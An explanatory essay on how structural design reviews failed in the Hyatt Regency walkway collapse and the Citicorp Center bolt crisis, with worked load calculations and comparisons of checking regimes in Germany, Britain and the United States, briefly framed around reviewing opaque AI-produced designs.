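# Design review failures in structural disasters, and what they imply for designs reviewers cannot understand

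## How a structural design is checked before it is built

Structural engineers work out how large the beams, columns, cables and joints of a building or bridge must be for it to stand up. Other people then examine the design before a contractor builds it, and often again during construction. A *design review* is any examination, at either stage, meant to find errors in the design.

In some well-documented structural failures, the design had passed every check even though a competent engineer could have found the flaw with ordinary calculations. Examples include two hotel walkways that fell in Kansas City in 1981 and a footbridge that fell near Miami in 2018. Software, including artificial intelligence, can now produce *opaque designs*, whose workings reviewers cannot trace or explain. The flaws reviewers missed in designs they could have understood are some guide to how they would do with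 opaque ones. Judging these cases requires a few terms and some idea of who checks what.

### A rod and a beam

Suppose a six-metre steel beam supports part of a floor and hangs from the roof by a vertical steel rod at each end. The floor and the people on it load each metre of the beam with 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a tonne, for a total of 60 kilonewtons. Each rod carries half, so the *demand* on it, the force it must carry, is 30 kilonewtons.

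A rod's *capacity* is the largest force it can carry before it fails. If the rod is 20 millimetres thick, cutting the screw thread leaves a cross-section of about 245 square millimetres. Common structural steel starts to stretch permanently at about 250 newtons per square millimetre. Multiplying the two gives a capacity of about 61 kilonewtons, twice the demand.

Building codes require a structure's capacity to exceed the expected demand, because crowds can be heavier than expected and steel can be weaker. The required excess is called the *safety margin*. Suppose the code asks for 1.6 times the expected demand. Each rod then needs a capacity of 48 kilonewtons, which it has.

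The rod is one part of the *load path*, the route by which weight and wind force travel through a structure to the ground. Here the weight goes from the floor into the beam, from the beam into a nut and washer underneath it, up the rod to the roof, and down the columns to the foundations. Each link has its own demand and capacity. If the thin steel of the beam would bend open around the washer at 40 kilonewtons, the connection falls short of the required 48, even though the rod is strong enough.

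That shortfall has no visible effect on an ordinary day. The connection carries its 30 kilonewtons and the floor stays up, so the error shows only under an unusually large crowd. Lawrence (2023), a director of the engineering firm Arup, made the same point in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, writing that an engineer can repeat one mistake for years and build up an impressive list of completed buildings, all of them flawed. A standing structure is thus weak evidence that its designers got it right. The safety margin cannot replace a check either, because the design rules in CEN's *Eurocode*, the common European code for structures, rest on the assumption that somebody provides adequate control and supervision during both design and construction.

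### From the calculations to the site

**Calculations.** The *engineer of record* is the licensed engineer legally responsible for a structure's design. This engineer usually leads a team, and colleagues in the same office are the first to look at the calculations. Lawrence counts the early, simple models as part of the checking, because a later, more detailed computer model should show the same overall behaviour. A team that goes straight to the detailed model can end up with something that is, in his words, "sometimes almost impossible to understand or check".

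**Contract drawings.** The office then turns the calculations into drawings and written specifications that contractors bid on. Architects and the engineers for heating and wiring compare these with their own drawings to find parts that would occupy the same space, but they do not check strength. Much of the reasoning stays in the calculations, so later readers' knowledge of the forces depends on what the engineer wrote down.

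In American steel construction a good deal hangs on this. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), the industry's technical institute, publishes rules for the trade, and under AISC's *Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings and Bridges* (2022) the engineer of record must choose one of three ways to settle each connection:

- The engineer designs it completely and draws it.
- An experienced detailer, the person who prepares the fabricator's drawings, selects or completes it from tables and other information that the engineer supplies.
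- A licensed engineer working for the fabricator designs it.

When someone else completes the design of a connection, the engineer of record must state the loads on it. The fabricator's engineer is entitled to rely on those loads, and AISC's commentary states that this engineer is not peer-reviewing the contract documents. If a stated load is wrong, the fabricator's engineer can calculate correctly and still design the connection for the wrong force.

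**Permit review.** A city or county building department examines the drawings before it grants a permit. Its reviewers check the engineer's assumed loads, the materials and the fire exits against the building code. How closely they examine the structure varies widely from place to place, and a reviewer with many projects will rarely recalculate a large frame. The engineer of record remains responsible for the design after the permit is granted. The fabricator may not have worked out the connections by the time of the review, so the city's reviewer may never see the design of a critical connection.

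The fabricator next prepares *shop drawings*, the detailed drawings of the parts to be made, and sends them to the designers for approval. The designers have 14 calendar days to respond unless the contract gives them longer. Their approval confirms that the fabricator has interpreted the contract documents correctly and that the engineer of record has reviewed and approved the connection details. It also allows the shop to start cutting steel. It does not cover the accuracy of detailed dimensions or whether the parts will fit together, which remain the fabricator's responsibility. A fabricator who wants to change a connection already shown in the contract documents must give written notice before sending the drawings. Fabricators must report any contradictions they find in the documents but are not required to search for them.

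The meaning of an approval has been contentious. In 1986 AISC worded the clause so that approval made the owner responsible for the adequacy of any connection detail the fabricator had developed. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2014), a trade journal, some engineers responded by striking the whole code from their project specifications, and in 1998 AISC reconstituted the committee in charge of it. The 2022 commentary explains that the engineer of record has the final word because only that person has all the information needed to judge how a connection affects the whole structure. AISC's *Requirements for Connections* (2025), a handout for building contractors, repeats that a review by the fabricator's own engineer does not replace this approval. According to Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update*, AISC has also added an "Approvals" section to its 2022 Specification, the standard engineers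 use to design steel buildings. The written duty is now clear, but it does not ensure that anyone recalculates a given joint within the 14 days.

**Site inspection.** Inspectors compare the finished bolts, welds, reinforcing bars and concrete with the approved drawings. Their job does not include checking whether the drawings are right. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), which sets the British rules for road bridges, defines "construction compliance" as agreement between the work and the documents already accepted. If the drawing shows the weak washer detail and the workers build it as drawn, the work passes inspection.

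### Four kinds of check

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) separated three processes that engineers tend to call "checking" and tried to measure how well each works. Their results are discussed in "How often design checks catch errors". The washer example shows how the three processes differ.

In a *self-check*, designers go over their own work. A designer who made a mistake multiplying the rod's area by its strength may well catch it. One who never thought of the washer will probably miss it again, because the second check uses the same list of things to calculate.

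In an *overview check*, a second person judges whether the result looks reasonable without recalculating it. A senior engineer would correctly judge 20-millimetre rods under a modest floor to be about right. This kind of check is good at catching results that are wrong by a factor of ten. It will catch the problem with the washer only if the senior engineer happens to look at that detail and has a feel for it.

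An *independent detailed check* is a recalculation of the design by someone who did not produce it. It has the best chance of catching an omission, but only if the checker follows the load path link by link from the drawings. A checker who just confirms the sums in the first engineer's calculation sheets will miss anything those sheets left out.

*Peer review* means a check by a separate firm. The term does not specify how thorough the check is, so a peer review may be a few days' reading of drawings or a complete recalculation. An outside firm does not share the design office's habits or answer to its managers, but its contract may exclude the structure's connections from the check.

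### What the rules require in Germany, Britain and the United States

In Germany, a checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*) from outside the designer's firm reviews the design with public authority. *Structural Safety and Failure Case Studies in Germany* (2022) describes this engineer as a trustee of the public administration and notes that a second system of independent supervision covers the building work. The details differ because each state has its own building law. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the building authority can assign a recognised checking engineer to review the stability calculations, according to *Test engineers for structural analysis Recognition* on FIM Portal, a government catalogue of public services. Brandenburg requires candidates for recognition to take a written and an oral examination, according to FIM Portal's entry for that state. Bavaria requires at least ten years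 of relevant practice, five of them spent preparing stability calculations, according to BayernPortal, the state's website for public services.

Independent inspection seems to apply to most building work. Schüßler-Plan's *Independent inspection of structures* describes it as applying to almost every construction project, though Schüßler-Plan is an engineering firm advertising the service. According to *Structural design type approval* from DIBt, Germany's national institute for building technology, a design that will be built in several places can be verified once, as a type.

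Other Europeans have asked whether independent checking is necessary if firms run good internal checks and hire better-qualified engineers. *Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017) examined both questions using examples from practice. Its author was a German checking engineer and so had a stake in the answer.

In Britain, the check required for a structure on a motorway or main road depends on how difficult the structure is. The rules go back to the early 1970s, when bridges at Yarra in Australia, Milford Haven in Wales, Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria failed during construction. After the Merrison Report on those failures, the ministry began to require a certificate that the design had been independently checked. It continued to examine design criteria and methods but not calculations, and the approving authority still does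 not review any calculations a designer sends it.

| Category | Typical bridge | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard design, single span under 5 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 1 | Standard design, simple single span from 5 m to under 20 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 2 | Anything outside the other categories | A separate team, possibly in the same organisation |
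| 3 | Any span over 50 m; also novel designs, and those with critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect | A team from a separate organisation |

These categories come from National Highways' February 2025 edition. A newer edition had replaced it by April 2026, so individual thresholds may have changed.

Checkers in this system must build their own analytical models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, although the two may talk to make sure their results are comparable. This rule guards strongly against copied errors. However, before detailed design begins, designer and checker both sign an approval in principle, which records the loads, methods and other criteria that the checker then follows. A wrong assumption in that document can therefore affect two otherwise independent calculations. The checker must report anything in the agreed basis that ought to change,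 but this helps only if the checker questions it.

American practice relies on the licence and liability of the engineer of record. No national rule requires a second firm to recalculate an ordinary building. Some states and cities, including New York, require a peer review for very tall or unusual buildings, and any owner can pay for one voluntarily. Without a peer review, a design gets only the routine checks between calculation and construction. The engineer of record does the most thorough of these checks on the steel connections, but is also the person most likely to overlook whatever the original design overlooked.

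The three systems differ in who picks the checker. In Germany, the authority can assign one. For British road structures, the designer proposes a checker and the authority must approve the choice. In the United States, an owner who pays for a peer review normally chooses the reviewer.

### When a flaw counts as understandable

A flaw is *understandable* here if engineers already knew the physics when they made the design, and if a calculation that a competent engineer of the time could do without new research would have shown that some part had too little capacity for its demand. The washer flaw meets both conditions.

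The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State, which collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, is at most a borderline case of design review failure. Wind had damaged earlier suspension bridges, but designers in 1940 had no accepted method for calculating the kind of oscillation that destroyed this one, so reviewers could not have been expected to calculate it.

The definition concerns what people could have worked out, not whether anyone had a duty to do so, so a flaw can be understandable even if every reviewer stayed properly within an assigned task. It is also easy to apply with hindsight. After a collapse everybody knows which joint to check, and the calculation may take ten minutes, but a reviewer beforehand has to pick out that joint from hundreds or thousands on the drawings, most of them sound.

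## The Hyatt Regency walkways, Kansas City, 1981

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, opened in July 1980. Its lobby was an atrium about 15 metres high, between a 40-storey tower and a lower block. Three walkways crossed the atrium, hanging from the roof on steel rods. On 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were there for a dance contest. At about 7:05 pm the fourth-floor walkway gave way and fell onto the crowd, along with the second-floor walkway beneath it.

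The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, to find the cause. Its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) counted 111 people killed and 188 injured, two of whom died later, for a total of 113 deaths. Later accounts usually give 114. The Los Angeles Times' news column *The Nation* (1985) gave that figure in December of that year, and a Missouri court used it in 1988, but neither explained the difference. Another of the injured probably died after the Bureau had closed its count, since its report came out only ten months after the collapse.

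### How the walkways hung

Each walkway had four spans of about 9 metres, with steel beams along the sides and a concrete deck. Its two ends rested on the buildings. At each of the three joints between spans, a *box beam* ran across the width of the walkway and held up the ends of the adjoining spans. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, made each box beam from two C-shaped steel channels about 200 millimetres deep, welded together along the top and bottom seams with their open sides facing each other to form a hollow box. Near each end of the beam, a vertical rod 32 millimetres thick passed through holes in the seams. The beam sat on a washer and nut threaded onto each rod.

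Each walkway therefore had six of these connections. The third-floor walkway hung separately, a few metres to one side. The two that fell hung one above the other, so the lower one's weight had to be carried past the upper one to the roof.

The weak point was the underside of the box beam. A channel gets most of its strength against a vertical force from its upright wall, the *web*. The nut pushed up in the middle of the box, on the seam where the thin edges of the two channels met. Those edges were about 5 millimetres thick and had to carry the whole force sideways to the webs. Under enough load they would bend, the weld would split, and the beam would slide down over the nut and washer. Engineers usually prevent this by welding in an upright plate, called a *stiffener*, or by putting a thick *bearing plate* under the beam to spread the force, but the Hyatt connections had neither.

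### One rod becomes two

The contract drawings showed a single rod at each position, running from the roof through the fourth-floor box beam to the second-floor one. According to Hoke (2007), the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), Havens found this impracticable because the rod needed a nut under the fourth-floor beam, about 9 metres above its lower end. Havens proposed two shorter rods instead. One would run from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other would start at that beam, about 100 millimetres further in, and hold up the second-floor walkway.

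We can find the effect of the change by adding up the forces on one end of the fourth-floor box beam. Let P be the load that one walkway places on one rod position, and N the upward force from the nut under the fourth-floor beam. The beam is not moving, so the upward and downward forces on it must be equal.

- **One rod.** The fourth-floor walkway presses down on its beam with P. The second-floor walkway presses on its own nut, further down the same rod, and never touches the fourth-floor beam. So N = P.
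- **Two rods.** The fourth-floor walkway still presses down with P. The lower rod now hangs from the fourth-floor beam and pulls it down with another P. So N = P + P = 2P.

The same thing happens when two people hang from a rope. Each person's hands support only their own weight if both grip the rope, but if the lower person holds the upper one's legs instead, the upper one's hands must support both people.

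The change did not alter the forces in the rods or on the roof. In both designs, the rods carried 2P above the fourth floor and P below it. Someone who considered only the rods and the roof could in good faith conclude that the designs were equivalent. The extra load appeared only at the nut, washer and thin steel of the fourth-floor beam.

To calculate P, the National Bureau of Standards used the crowd load in the design criteria, 4.8 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre or about 107 kN on one span, and the weight of the span according to the drawings, about 73 kN. Each box beam carried half the load of the span on each side and split it between two rods. That makes P about 90 kN and the load on the altered fourth-floor connection about 181 kN.

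### What the connection could carry

The Bureau's engineers had no handbook value for the strength of the joint, so they built copies of the box beams and loaded them until they failed. They also tested pieces of a box beam from the third-floor walkway, which the owner had taken down after the accident. The strength depended mainly on the amount of weld near the rod hole. They estimated from the welds in the wreckage that the six fourth-floor connections could carry between 81 and 86 kN each, with an average of 83 kN.

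The Bureau also had to estimate the load on the walkways that evening. It weighed the fallen spans, which averaged about 8% heavier than the drawings implied. A television crew had filmed the walkways minutes before the collapse, and from the tape the Bureau judged that 63 people was a credible upper limit for the two walkways together. Witnesses quoted in newspapers had given much higher numbers. On the most heavily loaded connection, the walkways' own weight contributed 84 kN and the people 11 kN.

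The people therefore supplied less than an eighth of the load on that joint. At two of the six connections, the estimated strength was slightly below the weight of the empty walkways, yet they had stayed up for about a year. The estimates there must be a little off, and the few tests on steel from the real walkways gave results towards the strong end of the range. But the joints clearly had almost no spare strength. The Bureau also considered whether dancing could have shaken the walkways down, and calculated that even a person dropping hard onto their heels beside a rod would have added only about 1% to the load.

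Kansas City's building code incorporated AISC's steel rules, which required every part of this joint to have a capacity of at least 1.67 times the design load.

| Fourth-floor connection | As built, two rods | As first drawn, one rod |
|---|---|---|
| Design load under the code | 181 kN | 90 kN |
| Capacity the code implied | 302 kN | 151 kN |
| Capacity estimated from tests | 83 kN | 91 kN |
| Heaviest load on the evening of the collapse | 95 kN | 51 kN |

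The last figure in the right-hand column is the heaviest load on any second-floor connection that evening, which is a reasonable estimate of what a single-rod joint would have carried.

Most accounts of the disaster include a figure of 31% from the Bureau's report. It is the heaviest load that evening, 95 kN, divided by the 302 kN that a joint designed to the code should have been able to carry. Readers often take it for the strength of the joint, which averaged 83 kN, or 27% of 302 kN. The Missouri Court of Appeals made this mistake in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), its ruling on the engineers' licences, where a footnote gives 31% as the capacity of the finished connection.

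The second figure, 60%, does describe strength. Had the rods stayed as drawn, the connection would have had a capacity of about 91 kN, against the 151 kN that the code implied. So the original design broke the code as well. The Bureau concluded that the connection would still have held that evening. As the table shows, the load on it would have been about 51 kN.

It is harder to say how long the original design would have lasted. The code's design crowd would have put about 90 kN on a joint that could carry about 91, and the real spans were heavier than the drawings implied, so a joint slightly weaker than average might have failed under a full crowd. The third-floor walkway hung on single rods but was wider and heavier, and its connections had only about 53% of the expected capacity. It survived the collapse, and its owner removed it five days later. The state commission that heard the engineers'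 case thought this walkway had a "high probability" of failing during the life of the building.

An engineer in 1978 could not have looked up or easily calculated the figure of 83 kN. AISC's manual did not include this type of joint, and the Bureau concluded that nobody could be reasonably certain of its capacity without tests or a proven model. The flaw still seems understandable, in the sense defined in the previous section, because a reviewer did not need the exact figure to question the joint. The steel specification already required stiffeners, or a check that the stress stayed low enough, wherever a concentrated force bears on a beam. A drawing that showed a heavy point load on thin steel and no stiffener should have prompted someone to ask for the calculation.

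The rods also failed a much easier check. The code allowed a 32-millimetre rod of ordinary structural steel to carry 95 kN, but each rod hanging from the roof had a code load of 181 kN. Finding this takes the same short multiplication as in the earlier worked example. The original design had the same problem, because the top of each rod held both walkways in that design too. The rods did not break in the collapse, but anyone who had checked them would have had good reason to look at what they were holding up.

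### The checks the walkways passed

G.C.E. International, a Missouri firm, did the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, was the engineer of record and put his seal on the structural drawings. His employee Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, managed the work day to day. The Missouri Court of Appeals noted that Duncan had never designed a similar system.

The trouble began in that office, where Duncan's preliminary sketches of the connection included some load information that the final drawings left out. The final drawings also showed no stiffeners or bearing plates, specified the wrong kind of weld and called for ordinary steel rods where the load needed high-strength steel. Gillum sealed the drawings without reviewing the sheet that showed the connection or making sure anyone else had. The mayor's office later tried and failed to obtain the original structural calculations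 for the federal investigators.

The city's codes office then made a routine review of the design, and two documents from that review survive. One is six pages of handwritten notes from March 1978 about how long the walkway steel would last in a fire. The other is a two-page summary of a meeting with the architects on 4 April, which led to an agreement to enclose the steel in fireproof gypsum board. The sheet of structural details that showed the connection is dated 12 May, so the notes can't show whether anyone at the city later examined the connection. The city approved plans that showed the single-rod detail, which violated its own code.

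The fire review also made the walkways heavier. The gypsum board accounted for about 13% of the weight of a typical span, and the Bureau could not tell whether the engineers had adjusted the structure to allow for it. By the balance of forces above, the board put about 10 kN on each fourth-floor connection once the rods had changed. That is nearly as much as the people on the walkways added to the worst-loaded joint on the night of the collapse. The reviewers were right to ask for fire protection, but someone should then have checked the strength of the joints again, and there is no sign that anyone did.

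Havens asked for the rod change by telephone. According to the engineers' account, which Hoke summarises, the structural engineer agreed on the understanding that a written request would follow, but it never came. One of the architects then asked Duncan about the new arrangement. Duncan's side later argued that the architect was asking only about its appearance. The Missouri Court of Appeals instead concluded from the architect's testimony that Duncan had assured him the design was structurally sound, although Duncan had not done the calculations needed to know that.

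The change then went into the shop drawings, which date from January and February 1979. Havens started the drawings itself but passed them to an outside detailer when its workload suddenly increased. According to Hoke, the detailer assumed that someone had already designed the two-rod connection and made no calculations for it. The drawings went to G.C.E. with a request for fast approval.

At G.C.E., a technician compared the sizes and materials of the steel parts with the design drawings. He asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and about the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". The balance of forces shows that this was true of the rods but not of the beam. G.C.E.'s own procedures required a detailed check of unusual connections such as this one, but nobody made it. The drawings showed the pieces of the joint separately,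 and Duncan did not work out, on paper or in his head, how the assembled connection would look. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings as reviewed.

Site inspectors had little chance of finding the problem. The owner's inspection agency, General Testing Laboratories, checked bolted connections in August 1979 but recorded that it could not reach the hanging walkways because of the metal decking or "difficulty of position". Reaching them would probably not have helped, because the flaw was in the approved drawings. The Bureau found that the builders had followed the shop drawings and that neither materials nor workmanship played a significant part in the collapse.

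The best opportunity came after a fatal construction accident at the hotel in October 1979, apparently the collapse of the atrium roof that the Missouri Court of Appeals describes. Investigators blamed poor workmanship for the roof collapse. But while looking into it, G.C.E. found that its own drawings for other parts of the atrium contained errors, and that its review had missed discrepancies in the shop drawings for those parts. The architect's daily log for 30 October records a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a remark by the team then inspecting the atrium's connections. The entry does not include the remark.

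The owner and architect now paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum told the owner's representative that "he would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The construction manager specifically asked for a check of the walkway steel, including the connections. The engineers checked only the steel of the atrium roof, but Duncan later told the construction manager that they had done the walkway check, and the firm's written report to the architects included the sentence "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory".

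Unlike in the earlier reviews, the client had asked for exactly the right check, had paid for it and had recent evidence that the drawings contained mistakes. The review failed because the people who promised the check did not carry it out, and the client had no independent way of knowing. The architect's question about the rods, the technician's question and the owner's request all went to the firm that had produced the drawings, and all three ended up with Duncan. No engineer from outside that firm ever recalculated the connection.

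### Who was supposed to have designed the connection

The state licensing board filed a complaint against Gillum, Duncan and G.C.E. in February 1984. Missouri's Administrative Hearing Commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision in November 1985. The board revoked all three licences in January 1986, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations two years later. On appeal, the argument was mostly about who was responsible, and the engineers disputed only five of the commission's 180 findings of fact, so the account of what happened is fairly secure.

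The case centred on a misunderstanding over one drawing. By custom, an engineer could leave the design of a steel connection to the fabricator, and the way the engineer drew the connection showed which of them was to design it. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the box-beam connections. Havens read the same drawings as showing a connection the engineer had already designed. The commission agreed with Havens. The drawings looked complete, and they lacked the loads a fabricator would have needed to design the connections.

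Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, wrote in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that either party could have designed the connection, but neither did because the drawings were ambiguous. The rod change made this worse, since Havens altered a design it thought was backed by calculations, and Duncan approved the change expecting Havens to do the calculations. AISC's current rules on connections, described in the previous section, address this kind of confusion.

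Some of the engineers' defence was a reasonable description of how offices worked. Gillum said he was responsible for roughly ten associate engineers, each with six or seven projects at a time, and could not personally oversee every detail. He said the connection on the contract drawings was only conceptual. He and Duncan both argued that leaving steel connections to the fabricator was standard practice, so the mistake was Havens's. Gillum also said he could not answer for shop drawings prepared by another company's employees, over whom he had no authority.

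The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected the argument from custom because it conflicted with a statute. Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any plans responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a sealed statement saying which documents he disclaimed. Gillum had attached none. The judges held that a custom has no legal force when it conflicts with a statute, so evidence about normal practice was irrelevant. They also noted that the law did not require a steel fabricator's employees to hold engineering licences. They reasoned that the legislature could hardly have meant to let a licensed engineer pass his responsibility to people whom the licensing board had no power to discipline.

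This reasoning let the court settle who was legally responsible without deciding how common the practice was. The defence was flawed even on the engineers' own view of the custom, because an engineer who wanted the fabricator to design a connection had to make that clear, and the drawings did not.

The court also rejected the engineers' other objections. They argued that "gross negligence" was too vague a term to take away a licence, but the court accepted the commission's definition of it as conduct showing a conscious indifference to a professional duty. The engineers also said that specifying the wrong steel for the rods could not count against them because the rods had not broken. The court replied that a licensing case concerns whether the engineer breached his duty, so the licences would have been at risk even if the walkways had never fallen. Finally, the engineers objected that the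 commission had treated many separate acts as grossly negligent. The judges considered the conduct as a whole, and remarked that the faults in the structural drawings might not have been critical if anyone had reviewed the shop drawings properly.

The court reversed one finding against Gillum. The commission had found him guilty of misconduct for failing to carry out the atrium review and falsely saying that his company had done it. The court thought the evidence fully supported this finding but reversed it because the board had never included the charge in its complaint. The court still treated the episode as evidence of his attitude to the job, and his licence remained revoked.

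Gillum was a member of ASCE, whose ethics committee found that he had violated its code and recommended expelling him. The society's board of direction considered the violation less serious. It called him "vicariously responsible" but "not guilty of gross negligence nor of unprofessional conduct", according to Hoke, and suspended him for three years. Records of the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing show that Alabama revoked his registration in June 1986, and that Colorado and then Wisconsin accepted the surrender of his registrations in 1987 and 1988. The Alabama and Wisconsin boards acted on Missouri's decision, so they add little independent judgement. Rechtien suspected that the scale of the disaster had influenced the appeal judges too, since their opinion repeatedly mentions how dangerous the walkways were.

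The ruling gave engineers of record a strong legal reason to look at connections that other people design. Rechtien was less confident about the review itself, and described the shop-drawing process as often poorly suited to significant design decisions. At the Hyatt, the engineer first heard about a change that doubled the load on six joints in a telephone call, and then received it as a few lines on a fabricator's drawing. A technician whose job was to compare sizes and materials spotted the change.

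## The Citicorp Center tower, New York, 1978

In 1978, three years before the Hyatt walkways fell, the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that Citicorp Center, a 59-storey office tower he had designed in Manhattan, was in danger of blowing down. As at the Hyatt, a steel fabricator had proposed a change to the connections, and the designers' own office had approved it. The tower never failed. LeMessurier arranged for welders to strengthen it that summer without telling the public why, and for decades engineers regarded the episode as a narrow escape. Since 2019, researchers at a US government laboratory have argued that the wind he feared was less dangerous than the wind he had designed for. If they are right, the 1978 check greatly overestimated the danger.

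### A tower standing on the middle of its sides

A church owned one corner of the block where the bank Citicorp wanted to build, and sold on condition that a new church would stand on the same corner, beneath the tower. To make room, LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, stood the tower on a central core and four legs about 35 metres high, one under the middle of each side. The building's corners extend 22 metres beyond the legs. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a New Yorker article about the tower, relies heavily on interviews with LeMessurier.

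The tower's legs stand under the middle of each face, so weight in the corners has to travel sideways to reach one. The steel frame has six tiers, each eight storeys high. On each face of each tier, two diagonal *chevron braces* run from the corners down to the middle, forming a V. The braces, 48 in all, carry their load to a column in the middle of each face, which continues below as a leg. As Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, the braces were designed to carry half the tower's weight and resist all of the wind's tendency to tip it over.

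The corner columns stop at the top of every tier, which made the forces simple enough to work out by hand. Because no continuous column can carry the force down at the corner, wind force in one brace passes into the brace on the adjoining face. Wind on any one face therefore loads braces on all four, which is unusual.

The frame was light, with about 25,000 tons of steel compared with 60,000 in the Empire State Building, and a light tower sways more. LeMessurier therefore put a *tuned mass damper* near the top, a 410-ton block of concrete that floats on a film of oil and moves against the sway. He meant it to keep the occupants comfortable and did not count on it for strength.

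### Welds become bolts

Each eight-storey diagonal had five joints. The construction drawings called for full-penetration welds, which fuse two pieces of steel so that the joint is as strong as the member. Bethlehem Steel, the fabricator, thought this stronger than necessary and offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit for using bolts. On 1 August 1974 LeMessurier's New York office, a joint venture with a local firm, accepted. Kremer (2002), an architecture professor, wrote in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* that LeMessurier's firm calculated the load on each joint, the fabricator designed bolts for that load, and the engineers approved the shop drawings.

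This was ordinary practice, and Kremer accepts that the bolts were adequate for the specified loads. But bolts sized for a specified load may be too weak if that load is underestimated, whereas the strength of a full weld does not depend on the wind estimate. The change therefore made the safety of the joints depend much more on the load calculation.

### How a 40% rise becomes 160%

Wind stretches some of the braces while the tower's weight squeezes them, so the bolts have to resist only the difference. Suppose the wind stretches a brace with a force of 1 and gravity squeezes it with a force of 0.75. The net pull on the bolts is 0.25. If a different wind raises the stretching force by 40%, to 1.4, gravity still cancels only 0.75 because the building's weight hasn't changed, and the net pull rises to 0.65.

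| | Wind tension | Gravity compression | Net pull on the bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind the joint was designed for | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wind force 40% higher | 1.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The net pull is now 2.6 times as large, an increase of 160%. Morgenstern reported both the 40% and the 160%, and Whitbeck and Plosky (2006) repeat them in *William LeMessurier*, a teaching case for engineers. Neither account gives the share of the wind force that gravity cancels, but it must be three-quarters, since the increase in net pull equals 0.40 divided by (1 − 0.75). If gravity had cancelled half, the net pull on the bolts would have increased by 80%, and if it had cancelled nine-tenths, by 400%. Both published figures come from LeMessurier, so this calculation shows only that they are consistent with each other.

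The subtraction also makes an ordinary safety margin smaller than it looks. With the safety factor of 1.67 that applied to the Hyatt connection, these bolts would have a capacity of about 0.42 and would fail when the wind tension reached 0.42 + 0.75, or 1.17. A 67% margin on the bolts is thus a 17% margin on the wind force. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the bolts would fail in a wind about 8% faster than expected.

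According to Morgenstern, AISC's formulas for joints in columns included a safety factor to guard against this leverage. The New York team had classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt, and so used fewer bolts. This mistake matters for the later dispute because it would have weakened the joints in wind from any direction.

### Two students

LeMessurier said he first heard about the bolts in May 1978, when he called New York to ask how the welds on Citicorp had gone. He was asking because a steel company had objected to the cost of welding a similar frame in Pittsburgh. The news did not worry him. In June a student called from New Jersey and said his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier explained that their position suited the building well, including in *corner winds* (also called quartering winds), which blow diagonally and strike two sides at once.

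Most retellings identify the caller as Diane Hartley, who was writing a Princeton thesis on the tower, but she dealt with Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in the New York office, and LeMessurier later said he had never spoken to her. Lee DeCarolis, a first-year architecture student in 1978, claims in *Citicorp Building* that he made the call, asked about the columns and the damper, and knew nothing about corner winds or bolts. His account matches LeMessurier's, including the interrupted meeting and the return call, but he recognised himself as the caller only after reading a published version of the story.

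Hartley, an outsider, carried out at least part of an independent check. She calculated the stresses from corner winds and found them much higher than those from wind on a face. She also noticed that the calculations Weinstein sent her lacked the initials a second engineer usually added after a check. Weinstein promised to send her his corner-wind calculations, but she never received them. He assured her that the building was safe and its design "more efficient". She quoted him in her thesis beside her own contradictory figures, and her supervisor, David Billington, queried the inconsistency.

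### The calculation

By Morgenstern's account, LeMessurier recalculated the braces because he thought the subject would make a good lecture for his students. The New York building code at the time required a calculation only for winds blowing squarely against a face, so he had originally used only those. He found that a wind at 45 degrees raised the force in four of the eight braces in each tier by 40%.

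The figure agrees with simple geometry. A diagonal wind with the same total force as a face wind pushes in each of the building's two main directions with about 0.71 of that force. In an ordinary braced frame, each face resists only the wind blowing along it, so every brace would carry less than its maximum load under a face wind. But in this tower each push loads all eight braces in the tier. The two loads add up to 1.41 times the face-wind load in four of the braces and cancel in the other four.

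On 24 July LeMessurier flew to New York and found that his team had considered only face winds when it approved the bolts and had left out the safety factor for columns. Two days later he visited Alan Davenport, who directed the wind tunnel at the University of Western Ontario and had tested models of the tower during its design. Davenport's group told him that the increase could exceed 40%, because a storm would also make the building vibrate, and calculated the force on each member with and without the damper. LeMessurier then checked the joints one at a time. The weakest was at the thirtieth floor, and he believed its failure would bring down the whole building.

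From New York's weather records, he estimated that a storm strong enough to break that joint would occur on average once every 16 years, or once every 55 years with the damper running. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such storm would be 96% without the damper and about 60% with it. The damper needed electricity, which a severe storm might cut off.

### The repairs

LeMessurier told the architect's lawyer and his own insurers. The insurers' lawyers called in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. On 2 August LeMessurier and Stubbins told Citicorp, and the bank's chairman, Walter Wriston, agreed to the repair at once. Welders would fix steel plates 50 millimetres thick over more than 200 bolted joints, reaching them from inside by removing the wall panels.

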